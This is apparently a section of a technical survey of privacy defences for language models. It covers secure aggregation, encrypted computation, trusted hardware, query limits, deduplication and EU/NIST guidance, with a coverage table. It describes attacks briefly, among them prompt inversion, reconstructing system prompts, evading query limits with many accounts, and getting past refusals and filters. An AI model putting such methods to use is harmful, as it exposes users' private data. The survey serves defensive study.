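Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total. Suppose three participants, A, B and C, have the values 3, 5 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one member adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 6.

| Participant | Private value | Masks | Number sent |
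|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10 + 4 | 17 |
| B | 5 | −10 + 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | −4 − 6 | −3 |

The server adds 17, 1 and −3 and gets 15, the correct total. In a real system, each participant masks every number in its update this way, using random numbers from a huge range so that the masked values look random. If a participant disconnects halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, so the system also needs a way to remove them.

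The server learns nothing beyond the total if everyone follows the protocol, but the total can reveal a participant's value. If A and B tell the server their values, it can subtract them from the total of 15 to get C's 7. If C misses the next round and the others' values barely change, the total drops to about 8, so the server can also estimate C's value. With text, an attacker may not need to separate the participants' contributions, as Shrikanth and colleagues showed by attacking combined updates.

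In 2022 Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese showed that a malicious server can get around the masks by sending participants different versions of the model. It gives A and B a version in which certain units never activate, so their gradients for those units are zero, and gives C a version that works normally. The masks still cancel, but the server's total for those units is now 0 + 0 + 7, which is C's gradient alone.

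Participants can block this by deriving their masks from the model they received, so the masks cancel only if everyone has the same version. A server could still alter every copy in the same way.

Secure aggregation works best together with differential privacy. If the server can see only the total, each of 100 participants can add a tenth of the noise it would need to protect its update alone. The total then contains as much noise as a trusted server would have added, assuming the participants add their share. With only five participants, each must add about 45% of the full amount.

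### Encrypted computation

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't read. As a loose analogy, 3 could be encoded as 2³, or 8, and 5 as 2⁵, or 32. Someone who multiplies 8 by 32 gets 256, which is 2⁸, and so has added 3 and 5 without needing to know that the exponents mattered. A real scheme also uses randomness and a secret key, and only someone with the key can read the result.

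In Liu and colleagues' method for federated fine-tuning with LoRA, each participant encrypts only selected columns of the matrix *A*, the half of the adapter that directly processes the data, because encrypting everything would be slow. The participants rank the columns by how much the model relies on them, and the server helps them agree on a common selection. The server then combines the encrypted columns separately from the unencrypted ones.

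In experiments on OpenLLaMA-3B and BERT-Large, the attacks tested recovered nothing from batches of eight or more examples, and accuracy stayed close to that of unprotected training. The method for choosing columns assumes that the numbers most important to the model's performance are also the most revealing, but a number that matters little to overall performance might still depend on a rare name.

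They also report reducing encryption overhead by 99.829% and communication overhead by 94.901% relative to a baseline method. The encryption overhead is therefore about 585 times smaller than the baseline's, but an operator can't work out from these figures how much slower the system is than one with no encryption.

All the participants share one key, so the protection fails if any of them gives it to the server. A participant could also read another's encrypted update by intercepting it, so each participant needs a secure connection. Encryption doesn't stop a participant from looking for the others' text in the combined result, since all of them can decrypt it. Liu and colleagues leave poisoning outside the scope of their work.

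Encryption can protect prompts too. In secure multi-party computation, the user splits each number into random shares for several servers. A 7 might become 4, −9 and 12, which add up to 7. Each server computes on its own shares, and none can read the prompt unless enough of them combine their shares. This would also protect the hidden states that expose so much text in split inference.

Speed has been the main obstacle to encrypted computation. In 2023, a three-server system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Split inference with Mistral 7B took about 120 milliseconds per token, roughly 2,500 times faster, though on different equipment. Researchers have since found faster methods of encrypted computation, but none of them prevents the answer from containing memorised text, because the user has to be able to read the answer.

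### Secure hardware

An alternative that needs less computation is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory. The hardware also produces a signed statement of what software it is running, called an attestation, which a user's device can check before sending a prompt. This is meant to hide prompts, hidden states and updates from the operator's staff and other software on the machine.

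A trusted execution environment slows the model down far less than encrypted computation does. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 processor, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries and almost none for the largest models.

But the user has to trust the hardware, and in October 2025 researchers published several attacks on it. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, to break protections from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between processors and newer DDR5 memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. An attacker with those signing keys could make an unprotected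 machine look protected. The researchers also extended the attack to Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threats they promise to stop. That exclusion is easier to accept for a guarded data centre than for edge computers at hundreds of small sites, where contractors and landlords may have keys. It also leaves users with no technical protection from an operator who is willing to open the machine.

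Secure hardware doesn't prevent every leak, even when it works as intended. An eavesdropper can still measure the size and timing of messages, and a customer can still ask the model for text it memorised.

### Restricting outputs and queries

Vassilev and colleagues suggest that providers withhold log-probabilities, disable settings such as logit bias, and limit how many queries each customer can send. These steps are easy to implement, but they take useful features away from honest customers.

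Query limits can slow prompt inversion. Measuring a single step of an answer could take 69,000 queries. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, this would take 69 days with one account, but only one day with 69 accounts. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around such limits, so the limits are better at making attacks harder than at preventing them.

Withholding log-probabilities still leaves the weaker attacks that use only the text of answers, and it does nothing for hidden states or gradients.

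A provider can also compare each answer with the system prompt and block answers that share too many word sequences with it. This catches copying but would miss a paraphrase, and an attacker can reconstruct what a system prompt says from answers that never quote it. Vassilev and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously proven these defences.

Padding streamed messages addresses traffic analysis, but it made the attack only slightly less accurate in Microsoft's test.

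### Giving the model less to memorise

Deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training data, has good experimental support. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that a passage that appeared ten times in the training data was generated by a language model about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. Deduplication is therefore a sensible first step for an organisation with many copies of the same files. It can't remove a secret that appears only once, and a program that looks for exact copies would miss tickets that use the same form with different names.

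Khowaja and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for fewer passes and on less data. Fewer passes plausibly reduce memorisation for much the same reason that deduplication does, and they use less of the privacy budget. Training on less data can use more of the budget, because each record is more likely to enter each batch. With batches of 100 records, that chance is 0.1% in a dataset of 100,000 records and 10% in a dataset of 1,000. With the same noise and number of steps, the smaller dataset gets a much weaker privacy guarantee.

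Neither measure does anything about gradient leakage, which doesn't depend on memorisation.

If private text is already in a model, a developer can try to remove it by "unlearning". Retraining the model without that text works but takes a lot of compute. Other methods use less compute by adjusting the existing weights, but Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that recovered text these methods had supposedly removed.

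### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers more attacks than a content filter would, but it tends to focus on finished models and public interfaces. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is still NIST's current edition, and NIST has noted only minor corrections since March 2025. The taxonomy is voluntary, and it describes attacks and defences but sets no required level of protection.

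NIST is developing more practical guidance, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST plans separate guidelines for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and developers. It released an annotated outline for predictive models in January 2026.

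OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. The 2025 edition includes disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in embeddings, and excessive use of resources. OWASP recommends limiting queries and restricting access to log-probabilities and logit bias. The list has no separate entry for gradient leakage, which makes sense because it is aimed at people who build applications on finished models.

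ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. Under the standard, developers who offer an interface to outsiders have to apply controls such as rate limits. They should also check that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct non-public training data.

In the European Union, data-protection law applies to a model if it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, explains that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. According to slides from the EDPB (2025), a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone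 could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence. Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a law firm's summary of an opinion on this question, lists the measures that count as evidence, including filtering the data, differential privacy, limits on outputs and full documentation. It also lists the attacks to test against: attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration, repetition of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. These all concern what a finished model reveals about its training data, which was the subject of the opinion. A company could pass every test and still expose updates during training or prompts during use.

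The EDPB published two relevant drafts in July 2026. One would replace the 2014 opinion on anonymisation by the EDPB's predecessor. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), this draft takes a "relative" approach, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Iceland's Data Protection Authority, in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), says the assessment depends on whether someone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer information about a person.

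This approach fits the technical evidence well. A server that has a model's first layers can turn hidden states back into text, which is much harder without those layers. The hidden states might therefore count as personal data for the server but not for an outsider, although a regulator would also have to consider whether the outsider could get the layers. Consultation on the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) ran until October 30, 2026, and the final version may differ.

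The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), concerns private organisations that collect training data from the web. It suggests excluding some kinds of website and data from the start, then filtering what remains by its syntax or replacing real data with synthetic data. A syntax filter can find phone numbers, which have a recognisable form, but it would have trouble detecting a sentence that reveals a neighbour's illness without naming anyone.

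### Coverage by channel and attack

The five operators with a shared ticket model would need several of these defences at once. Secure aggregation would hide each operator's update from the supplier, and noise added by the operators would protect the combined update. They would also have to check that everyone received the same model, remove duplicate tickets and plant canaries before training. A false ticket could still cause the finished model to give a wrong answer, because these measures protect only the training data.

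In the table, "proof" means a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, "experiment" means tests showed some protection, and "none" means there is no evidence of protection. Tampering covers poisoning and adversarial perturbation.

| Defence | Text in the training data | Updates sent during training | Prompts and other text at use time | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Proof, per record and only if ε is small | Proof, if participants add the noise before sending | None | Proof against very few poisoned records; none against hundreds, or against perturbation |
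| Secure aggregation | None | Proof that an honest-but-curious server gets only the sum; experiments recovered text from sums | None | None; it makes poisoned updates harder to find |
| Homomorphic encryption of updates | None | Proof for the encrypted part, if nobody gives the server the key | None | None |
| Multi-party computation for prompts | None | None | Proof, if the servers don't collude; the answer itself can still leak | None |
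| Secure hardware | None | Depends on trust in the hardware; physical attacks have broken it | Depends on trust in the hardware; traffic stays visible | None |
| No log-probabilities or logit bias | None; book extraction worked without them | None | Experiment: prompt inversion recovers less | None |
| Padded messages | None | None | Experiment: topic detection becomes slightly less accurate | None |
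| Pruned hidden states (PriPert) | None | None | Experiment, against an attack that may not have adapted fully | None |
| Deduplication | Experiment, for repeated text | None | None | None |
| Fewer training passes | Indirect, from experiments on repeated text | None | None | None |
| Refusals and content filters | Experiment: they stop some extraction, but researchers bypassed them | None | None against inversion from permitted answers | Experiment: detectors caught few or none of the false log entries |
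| Removing outsiders' text from telemetry | None | None | None | Experiment: it stopped every false log entry tested |
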